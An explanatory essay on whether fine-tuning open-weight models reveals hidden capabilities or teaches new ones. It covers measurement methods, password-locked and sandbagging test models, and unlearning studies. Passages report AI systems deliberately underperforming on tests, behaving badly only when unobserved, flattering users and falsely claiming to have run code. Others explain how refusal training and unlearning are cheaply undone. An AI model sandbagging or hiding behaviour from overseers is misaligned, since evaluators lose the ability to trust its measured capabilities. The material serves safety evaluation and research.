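# Does adversarial fine-tuning of open-weight models reveal latent capability or teach new capability?

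## What does fine-tuning change, and what would count as revealing or teaching?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model or train it further. Most people who train one further have a harmless aim, such as making it better at writing in a minority language or drafting legal documents. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training with a harmful aim. An attacker might do it, or a developer might do it to test how far an attacker could get.

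Suppose that after such training the model does much better on a test of, say, knowledge useful for biological weapons. The training may have brought out a capability the model already had, or it may have taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why the difference matters in practice. A latent capability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it, whereas a missing one has to come from outside the model, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. The two cases can look identical before training, because a model that cannot answer gets the same bad score as one that can but doesn't.

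### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. A weight is the strength of one connection, and a large model has billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model's outputs get closer to what the trainer wants.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. To predict textbooks, forum posts and computer code well, it has to learn a good deal of what they are about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Casper,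 O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. That is some reason to suspect, before looking at any experiment, that much of what fine-tuning brings out was already there, though it doesn't settle any particular case.

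Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them again for other purposes. There are several methods, which differ in the training signal the model gets.

Continued pretraining applies the original training task to new documents. The model is trained to predict every word, so papers on a subject missing from its earlier training data give it a lot to learn.

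In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. Training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the example answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for an answer the model already gave half the time and about 10 bits for one it gave once in a thousand times, so training pushes hardest on the answers the model was least likely to give.

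Reinforcement learning supplies no example answers at all. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write down what the ideal result would be. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, R(y) the score of that answer and β the strength of the penalty. The trained model then gives y with a probability proportional to

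p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Some invented numbers help here. Take a correct answer that the original model produces once in 1,000 attempts, score correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and let β be 0.1. The exponential factor for the correct answer is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability goes from 0.1% to roughly 96%. On a test that allows one attempt per question, this would look like an ability from nowhere. But put in zero for p₀ and the result is zero whatever the score, since a reward cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes. (Real training runs only approximate this ideal.)

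Neither the training method nor a higher score shows whether fine-tuning taught a model something new or revealed what it could already do. Li and Liu point out that the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on where the example answers come from. Answers from a stronger model can introduce things that the trained model would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning can also reach new solutions when the trainer combines it with search, or with tools that bring in outside information. Continued pretraining on familiar material may do little more than refresh what the model had already partly learned.

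### Three reasons why a score can rise

One reason is that the model stops refusing. Most developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal on a capability test counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have given the right one. Refusal removal is fine-tuning that undoes this training without trying to make the model more capable. It seems to be easy. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that used fewer than 100 training examples to reverse techniques designed to make open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning. Refusal removal is also common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model that no longer refuses.

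The score can also rise because the model gets better at using the capability it already has. The test might require the model to answer with a single letter when it usually writes an essay, to run a search tool, or to keep going for forty steps when it tends to stop after ten. Donoway and colleagues treat answer format as separate from capability. A format contains little to learn, so the model picks it up quickly and scores jump early, while the substance of its answers improves more slowly and takes more data. They advise researchers to score only the part of the output that holds the answer, so that the early jump isn't mistaken for a gain in capability.

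Finally, the model may have gained knowledge or skill that it lacked before. People tend to imagine this when they hear that someone trained a model to be dangerous.

An invented example shows how these causes add up. A research team tests Model A on 200 open-ended questions about a hazardous subject. As released, the model refuses most of them and scores 5%. After the team fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses, it scores 40%. After practice on the answer format with questions from unrelated subjects, it scores 48%. After training on new documents about the hazardous subject, it scores 55%. Model B goes through the same steps.

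| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 5% | 5% |
| No longer refuses | 40% | 9% |
| After practice on the answer format | 48% | 12% |
| After training on new documents | 55% | 55% |

Fine-tuning raised both models' scores from 5% to 55%, but the gains had different sources. Of Model A's 50 points, 35 came from removing refusals, 8 from the format and 7 (14 of the 200 questions) from the documents. The documents accounted for 43 of Model B's 50 points. Someone who wanted to misuse Model A could get most of the gain by downloading a version that doesn't refuse. To get most of Model B's gain, that person would need the documents and the means to train on them, or would have to wait for someone else to train the model and share it.

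If the test used four-option multiple choice instead of open-ended questions, a model that knew nothing would still rise to about 25% by guessing once it started to answer. Part of a jump like Model A's first one could then be luck.

Even a stage-by-stage table can mislead, because the order of the stages affects the result. Suppose the team had trained Model A on the documents first, with its refusals still in place. As released, the model scored 5%, an eighth of the 40% it could get right. At that rate, if the documents had added the same 7 points of underlying ability, the measured score would have risen by less than one point.

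The opposite mistake is probably more common. Fine-tuning on benign data can accidentally wear away a model's safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. So the documents alone might have stopped Model A refusing. The team would have seen the score rise from 5% to about 47% and credited the documents with all 42 points, when 35 of those had nothing to do with their content. A sensible check is to remove the refusals before measuring anything else, and then to train a second copy on documents about an unrelated subject. Any gain the two copies share did not come from the hazardous content.

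### Working definitions

Fine-tuning reveals a capability if the model could already show it before fine-tuning, within a stated budget of attempts, data and compute, and the training only makes the model show it reliably. Researchers often call this elicitation. Fine-tuning teaches a capability if it adds knowledge or skill that nobody could have elicited from the model beforehand within that budget.

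The clause about the budget matters because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost every string of words, including the correct answer to any question. If "already there" meant only that the model could conceivably produce the answer, everything would be latent in every model and there would be nothing left to teach. Li and Liu make this point and propose a stricter standard, accessible support, which covers only the behaviours a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training.

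Take again the answer that comes up once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who allows the model 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it and will reasonably conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who allows 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance. If fine-tuning then makes the answer come up every time, the first person will say that the training taught it and the second that the training revealed it. Both are right, relative to their budgets. (The second person also needs some way to recognise the one good answer among thousands of bad ones. Without that, the extra attempts are of little use.)

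The same goes for compute. With unlimited compute, someone could more or less repeat pretraining on any data they chose, and it would be odd to say the resulting capabilities were latent in the original model.

A budget for revealing should restrict what the fine-tuning examples contain as well as how many there are. Even fifty examples can supply the tested facts if they state them, so the budget should allow only data that leave out the knowledge under test. Examples that show how to lay out an answer, on subjects unrelated to the test, would qualify because they can't have supplied those facts.

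Under these definitions, Model A's rise from 5% to 40% counts as revealing. The further rise to 48% most likely does too, since the practice questions came from other subjects. The last 7 points may count as teaching, though the documents may also have helped the model recall some things it had seen in pretraining.

Skills are harder than facts to classify as revealed or taught. A model may manage each step of a long procedure but hardly ever complete the whole. If fine-tuning then makes it succeed consistently, it may have learned a new skill, or it may only have become more reliable at using old ones. The definitions decide this by counting how often the model completed the procedure within the budget before fine-tuning, but the answer depends on the budget, and reasonable people will choose different ones. Li and Liu concede that their own notion, which they offer as a diagnostic aid,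 also has no single correct way of being measured. Donoway and colleagues instead measure in bits how much generalizable information the model absorbs from its fine-tuning data.

### Why the question arises for open weights

Fine-tuning can change closed models too, and some companies sell it as a service, but they keep the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that when something goes wrong, such a company can update the safety filters, cut off a user's access, monitor how people use the model, or shut it down. A developer that has published the weights can't do any of this to copies people have downloaded.

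Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which meant it could no longer return all users to an earlier version. By the time they wrote, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one on disk.

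So before release, the developer has to judge what the model could do after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues say the relevant capability is whatever a well-resourced outsider could extract that way. For Model A that means at least 40%, and the reassuring 5% for the model as it stands is close to irrelevant.

How far above 40% to go depends on who is likely to try, which is why the budget in the definitions matters. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who don't modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They think the largest models are out of reach for many would-be attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. But if one capable team does the work and posts the result, ordinary users can download it.

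*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for open-weight models. OpenAI had tried this kind of test, which it called malicious fine-tuning, on gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

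## How much information does it take to reveal a capability, and how much to teach one?

A developer that fine-tunes its own model before release gets one score from before and one from after. As the invented Models A and B showed, it can tell little from those two scores about whether the training revealed a capability or taught one. It may learn more from the training process itself. If a latent capability takes less training to bring out than a missing one takes to teach, the difference should be visible during training. Donoway and colleagues call their measure of the information a model absorbs excess description length (EDL), and anyone with the training logs and some held-out test questions can calculate it.

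### Loss as the length of a message

The loss on an answer, −log p, is also the length in bits of the shortest message that would convey the answer to someone with the same model, with the logarithm taken in base 2. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the correct answer to a four-option question in as few binary digits as possible. If neither has any idea which option is likely, she needs 2 bits, because two binary digits have four possible combinations. If both have a copy of a model that puts a 50% probability on option B, they can agree in advance to use a single digit for B and longer strings for the others, so sending B takes 1 bit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over many answers.

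Donoway and colleagues use Alice and Bob to describe a fine-tuning run. Both start with identical copies of the original model and agree on every detail of the training procedure. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob, who decodes it. Both then train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. Alice encodes the next answer using the updated model, and they repeat the process until the end of the dataset. Bob then has the complete fine-tuned model, though Alice sent him only encoded answers and no weights.

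The total length of the message is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example. Statisticians call this scheme prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Training on the same data again adds nothing to the length, since Bob already has all the answers.

Some of what Alice sent is of no lasting use to the model. Even after training it can't predict every new answer with certainty, and Bob would still need some bits per answer for fresh questions of the same kind. Donoway and colleagues subtract that remainder once for every training example:

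EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on held-out questions. Each example therefore adds how much worse the model was doing at that point than at the end of training.

Two invented models, C and D, are trained on test questions with four options each. Both start at a loss of 2 bits per answer, which is pure guessing, and end at 0.5 bits, which means giving the right option a probability of about 71%. Model C's loss falls in a straight line over 10 examples, averaging 1.25 bits, so Alice sends 12.5 bits. The finished model would need 5 bits for 10 new answers, so the EDL is 7.5 bits. Model D's loss falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples, so Alice sends 1,250 bits. The finished model would need 500 bits for 1,000 new answers, so the EDL is 750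 bits.

Nobody could tell the two models apart by their losses before and after training, yet Model D took in a hundred times as much information. The size of the dataset doesn't explain this. If Model C had gone through all 1,000 examples too, its loss would have stayed at 0.5 after the tenth, and the other 990 would have added nothing. (In absolute terms 750 bits is still tiny, about as much as 94 characters of plain text.)

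The bit counts suggest that Model C already had the capability and Model D had to learn it, but interpreting them also requires the size of each model's improvement, because a run in which the model learns nothing also has an EDL near zero. Donoway and colleagues associate revealing a capability with few bits for a large improvement, and teaching one with many bits relative to the improvement.

### What the measure counts

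Donoway and colleagues work through several deliberately simple cases, which are useful for seeing what EDL picks up and what it leaves out.

If a researcher shuffles the answer key so that the training answers are unrelated to the questions, the model may still memorise them all after enough passes through the data. But it could only guess each answer the first time it came up, at 2 bits each, and it still can't do better than guess on the test. The two terms of the formula therefore cancel and EDL is about zero, at least if the model wasn't overconfident to begin with. This means EDL doesn't count rote learning that doesn't carry over to the test. It also gives researchers an easy check on their experiments, because a large EDL on shuffled answers would point to a fault in the measurement.

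A single training example can greatly change a model's behavior when the example only has to show which of several familiar things to do. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2", or that this is a simple addition problem. All of these replies are correct, and one example shows which kind the trainer wants.

As an invented example, suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules for answering yes/no questions, and only one of them gives "yes" to the first training question. The model then assigns "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the correct answer is "yes", the loss is 3 bits, and the model can now apply the right rule to every later question. In a pretrained model, the eight rules would be capabilities it already has, which is why a tiny amount of training could have such a large effect.

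Donoway and colleagues overstate this point in one place. They write that the information an answer gives about the rule, averaged over the possible answers, can equal the whole uncertainty about the rule even when the answer is nearly predictable. That can't be right, since a yes/no answer conveys at most one bit on average. The answer gave 3 bits only because it was an unlikely "yes". Seven times out of eight it would have been "no", which eliminates only one of the eight rules. The practical lesson about revealing still holds, but a single example has to be well chosen or lucky.

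Teaching looks different when a capability consists of many separate pieces. Let the test cover 100 unrelated facts, and let training examples come at random from the same 100. Say that the model guesses, at 2 bits, on any fact it hasn't met, and is certain of the answer after meeting it once. (Real models usually need more than one exposure to a new fact.) Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy packets at random until they have the full set. With K facts worth Δ bits each, Donoway and colleagues derive

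EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

For 100 facts at 2 bits each, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Facts met so far | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 39 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 179 | 83 | 107 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.20 |

After 10 examples the model has learned about 10 facts but still guesses on about 90% of the test, so hardly any of the information it absorbed counts as generalizable. EDL per example then rises, peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of facts, and falls once most examples are repeats. When fine-tuning reveals a capability, according to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example falls from the start because most of the gain comes from the earliest examples. They treat this difference in shape as the main way to tell the two processes apart. An advantage over the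 raw bit count is that nobody has to decide how many bits is "many".

The difference in shape depends partly on the size of the smallest dataset, though. If someone trained Model C on datasets of two, five and ten examples, its EDL per example would also rise, because a model whose loss falls in a straight line gets more out of each example until the loss levels off. A researcher whose smallest dataset had ten examples would see only the decline.

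The answer format can also produce a false signal. If Model D has to write "The answer is C" rather than "C", EDL per example first falls as the model finishes learning the format, as it does when fine-tuning reveals a latent capability. It rises only with more data, when the model starts to learn the task itself. Someone who tried only small datasets and scored the whole sentence instead of the letter would mistake a missing capability for a latent one.

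EDL also weights each piece of knowledge by how often the test requires it. If a new piece of knowledge lowers the loss by 2 bits on every question that needs it, but only 1 question in 100 does, the average loss falls by 0.02 bits. This weighting is sensible for measuring general ability but less suitable for measuring danger, because one rarely tested step may be all that an attacker is missing. An evaluator who cared about that step would have to build a separate test for it.

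### Experiments that vary what the model already knew

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports the main experiments with EDL, which cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of the best performance it could reach. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues, who previewed the results in their theoretical paper, list models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with 1 to 14 billion parameters, plus one named after TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. As they had predicted, EDL fell with dataset size when training revealed a capability and rose at first when training taught one.

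That pattern would be weak evidence by itself, because a hard task might take many bits whatever the model knew beforehand. So the researchers changed what the model knew and kept the target task the same. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication written with an operator sign, as in 7 × 8, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve for EDL per example changed from the teaching shape to the revealing shape. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to almost zero.

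The multiplication experiment is the best reason to take EDL seriously, because difficulty can't explain a difference between two runs on the same task. But the conditions were unusually good, since the researchers had taught the model themselves and knew what it had already learned. Nobody knows this about a large pretrained model and a subject like virology, where the training data probably covers some parts many times and others not at all.

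The experiments also covered the number of weights that training can change. Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when a task contains more information than the added weights can absorb. Donoway and colleagues estimate that LoRA starts to fall behind at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when fine-tuning reveals a capability, and at 1 bit or more when it teaches one.

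Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The comparison is loose because they measured whole models, not LoRA's added weights. The threshold for teaching a capability is near that limit, which makes sense if teaching fills the available storage. The threshold for revealing one is 20 to 200 times lower, so storage is probably not what limits small sets of added weights when revealing a capability. Donoway and colleagues say the theory behind these thresholds is an open question.

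### How few weights have to change

If revealing a capability takes so little information, a very small change to the weights should be enough. Donoway and co-authors had already tested this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) by training only a randomly chosen set of parameters and comparing the result with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and recovered performance across task types, model families and model sizes.

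If each of the 100 parameters is a 16-bit number, together they can hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of text, which is far too little for the content of a textbook. Most of whatever produced the gain must have been in the billions of unchanged weights, so the result is evidence that fine-tuning revealed the capability rather than taught it.

It is less clear what the gain consisted of. Part of the gap that 100 parameters closed may have been due to answer format, which a purely pretrained model has not practiced. "Up to 50%" is also the best case, not the typical one.

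A similar-looking result is much weaker evidence. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* describes a method that sets fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero, changes nothing else, and matches full fine-tuning at the largest model sizes tested. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.05% is 4 million weights, and the choice of which 4 million to delete can encode tens of millions of bits, enough for several books. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can work through a small fraction of the weights, but not that the model already had the capability.

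Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the idea into a detection method and tested it on models whose behaviour they already knew. They trained five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each to misbehave in one way, such as endorsing a user's faulty reasoning or leaving out an obvious risk, but only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the output. Five matching controls always behaved well. Ten kinds of attack, such as writing the start of a bad answer for the model to continue, didn't separate the misbehaving versions from the controls.

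Kane and colleagues then trained all ten models on open examples of the misbehaviour while updating only a random 5% of the parameters. Each model with a hidden habit learned it faster than its control did. When they left out the controls and trained every model on all five kinds of misbehaviour, four of the five models readily learned their own habit but not the others. The fifth model, which quietly left lists of tasks unfinished, hardly learned its own habit at that setting.

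The difference between models disappeared when too few parameters were trained, because no model learned anything, and when all of them were trained, because every model learned the behaviour. With 5% of parameters trained, the method also worked on an unmodified open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training on examples of false claims about code, the model reached 64% of the score it got when all parameters were trained, compared with 0% for each of the other two behaviours.

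Kane and colleagues were looking for tendencies, though, rather than capabilities. Google's Gemma 3 learned to express distress, which it is already prone to do in long conversations, with 5% of the parameters, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma could almost certainly write Greek before fine-tuning, but it didn't tend to do so when someone wrote to it in English. A model can therefore need a lot of training to start doing something it could already do, so slow learning doesn't prove that a capability is missing. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often their method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

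### How far to trust the count

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and the data. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times smaller, Model C might need 100 examples for its loss to come down instead of 10. Its EDL would then be 75 bits instead of 7.5, even though the original model was the same. Donoway and colleagues prove this dependence with a similar tenfold change and call it a feature, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information.

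That is reasonable for comparing procedures, but it is a drawback for determining what a model already contained, which shouldn't depend on the learning rate. Holding the procedure fixed makes comparisons between models fairer. Judging what an attacker could do requires the smallest EDL with which competent training reaches a given performance, and any single run gives only an upper limit on that number.

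Bad training can also lower the EDL, even below zero. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make the model worse on new questions. Too high a learning rate can violate this condition, and so can training for too long on a small dataset. If someone trained Model C until it had memorised its ten examples and its test loss rose to 2.5 bits, the EDL would be 12.5 − 25 = −12.5 bits. Donoway and colleagues report non-negative averages in practice when they tune the training well.

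Measurement error is a problem when the true EDL is small. The formula multiplies the test loss by the number of training examples, so an error of 0.03 bits in the test loss becomes 30 bits over 1,000 examples, four times Model C's entire EDL. Small datasets are therefore safer for detecting that training revealed a capability. *Requential Coding* makes a related criticism of the Alice and Bob scheme. Alice has to transmit the exact training data however little the model learns from them, so the message gets very long when the data are hard to predict. In the paper's alternative, a teacher model selects training samples from the student model's own outputs, and Alice sends only the selections, which require bits only where the two models disagree. EDL partly avoids this problem by subtracting the final loss, but it then depends on a small difference between two large numbers.

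Runs that both reveal and teach are also hard to classify. Suppose that, in the test with 100 facts, a model already has 60 of them stored but doesn't produce them, and lacks the other 40. If 10 examples are enough to get it to produce the stored facts, that part takes about 6 bits. The 40 missing facts take 2 bits each, or 80 in all. Teaching then accounts for 93% of the 86 bits, even though 60% of the improvement on the test comes from revealing. Anyone who classified the run by its total would call it teaching and overlook how far an attacker could get with the first 10 examples. *Bits That Count* claims only that EDL identifies the predominant mechanism. To see both parts, researchers would have to plot the improvement against the bits over the course of training.

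Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, where Alice has example answers to send. They say that applying it to reinforcement learning needs further work. Researchers studying reinforcement learning more often count how many problems a model can solve at least once in k attempts (pass@k).

None of the tasks named in these experiments tests a hazardous capability, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons or skill at cyberattacks. The closest is Kane and colleagues' attempt to get a model to recommend hard drugs, which tested the model's inclinations rather than its capability. A developer that already fine-tunes its model on hazardous material before release would have the training losses on file, so the calculation would take little extra work. Choosing what to score would be harder. A realistic question about a dangerous procedure needs a long written answer,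 and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The model would absorb many bits about the wording of the training answers, and the developer would have to separate those from the bits that make the answer dangerous.

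## Can fine-tuning bring back a capability known to be hidden in a model?

In the multiplication experiment in *Bits That Count*, the researchers knew what the model had already learned. Other researchers make sure of this by hiding a capability on purpose. They train a model that does a task well to do it badly, then test whether more fine-tuning restores its performance. They measure the original performance first, so they know how much there is to recover, and they can limit the fine-tuning data to an amount too small to teach the capability from scratch.

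Natural cases would be better evidence, but Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that researchers know of only a few capabilities that a model had but that prompting failed to bring out.

### Locking a capability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned capable models on two sets of examples. In one set, the prompt contained a password, by default the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and the example answer was good. In the other, the password was missing or wrong, and the answer came from a much weaker model. The fine-tuned models do well with the password and about as badly as the weak model without it. The password contains no information about the problem, so the gap between the two scores is capability that the models have but don't show without the password.

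The researchers then tried to close the gap without using the password. They tested four main tasks: writing code, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. On the three tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution. A model can't learn to solve thousands of other competition problems from one worked solution, so nearly all of the gain in mathematics must have come from abilities the model already had.

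The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below the scores they reached with the password, however many answers the researchers used. On the code-explaining task, even good reference answers left a large gap. The gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate, presumably because the locked model could reproduce those more easily. In its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that a low score after that kind of training is weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be.

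Unlocking also spread. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered the others, and a model locked on both code and mathematics improved at both after training on either. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password. (The locks with several passwords were worse to begin with, though, and the spread between MMLU subjects was uneven.)

Reinforcement learning was less dependable. It is the natural method when testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, which may be the case when a model is more capable than they are. It recovered most of the hidden performance on the two code tasks. On mathematics, it did much worse when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model so weak at mathematics that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. It generally failed with models locked into producing random text. A few mediocre demonstrations often helped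 it get started. All of these models had the hidden capability, so a failed attempt at reinforcement learning is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

### Locks that are harder to open

In *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025), Hofstätter and colleagues set out to make hidden capabilities harder to recover. Alongside ordinary password-locked models, they made some by circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that, on chosen inputs, its internal activity no longer resembles the activity that used to produce an answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model. On writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged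 Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) starts from the same contrast between fine-tuning and steering.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published at the end of 2025, describes a more adversarial test run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they did worse on tests than they could. A blue team had to find out which two. It classified only one model correctly at first, and two once it was allowed to train them. Recovering the hidden ability was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both sandbagging models, although for one of them the researchers established this only after the game.

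That model, called Oak, hid its ability only on a set of computer-security exercises. The password raised its score there by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so most of the gain from training probably came from something other than undoing the lock. Honest models improved too, one of them by 10 points on a difficult science test. Even a single example can teach a model if it contains the answer. Most of the models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

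Training on other tasks did not restore Oak's hidden ability. Oak was not underperforming on those tasks, so the training presumably had nothing to undo. In the earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues, unlocking did spread from one subject to others, but the subjects used for training were themselves locked. Cedar, the other sandbagging model, underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and one demonstration from the science test raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points.

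Removing refusals also improved none of the models and lowered most of their scores, although it had worked on locked models in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test. A developer who sees no improvement after removing a model's refusals therefore can't conclude that the model has no hidden capabilities.

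### Facts that unlearning was meant to remove

Password-locked models show what fine-tuning can recover when experimenters already know that the capability is there. But researchers dispute whether unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, actually removes it. If someone retrains the model on the targeted facts and its score goes up, the retraining may have taught them again. Researchers had tried measuring how quickly the facts came back, but nobody could say how quick the recovery had to be to show that the model had never lost them.

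Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the model answers the test questions correctly, the retraining can't have supplied the answers, so they must have survived in the weights.

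If the two groups are independent, this separates revealing from teaching better than an overall rise in score does, because the training data leave out the facts being tested.

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Deeb and Roger first removed overlapping questions from WMDP. They tried three unlearning methods. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining. This comparison avoids counting gains from getting used to the questions as recovered knowledge.

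The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing on four-option questions already scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would have a "recovery rate" of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

The design's weak point is its assumption that the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger tested this assumption with randomly generated birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on four-fifths of them. It got at most 31.2% of the rest right, not far above chance. They couldn't run the same test on the pretraining facts because there was no copy of Llama 3 that hadn't been trained on them.

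Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that fine-tuning can appear to recover knowledge a model never had. They fine-tuned a small model on some of a set of questions about fictional authors. The model was released before the questions were written, so it couldn't have known the answers, but its accuracy on the other questions still rose significantly. The questions must have shared patterns that gave some of the answers away. Without such a control, an experimenter would have reported the improvement as recovered knowledge.

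Patterns are unlikely to explain the whole 88%, since they would have to raise the score of a model that lacks the knowledge from chance to nearly the original's level. Much less training can also restore a score. Feng and colleagues recount an experiment by Łucki and co-authors in which unlearning cut a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples, all from material the model was meant to keep, brought it back to 62.4%. Five such examples could hardly have taught the model enough biology to produce that gain. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) relays the conclusion that unlearning is about as fragile as ordinary safety training, because both mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

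Later studies mostly found similar results. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes models that answered none of the questions they had been trained to forget from another dataset. After retraining on a tenth of those questions, the worst-affected model answered more than 60% of the rest correctly. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a new method and reports that neither it nor the older methods tested withstood fine-tuning.

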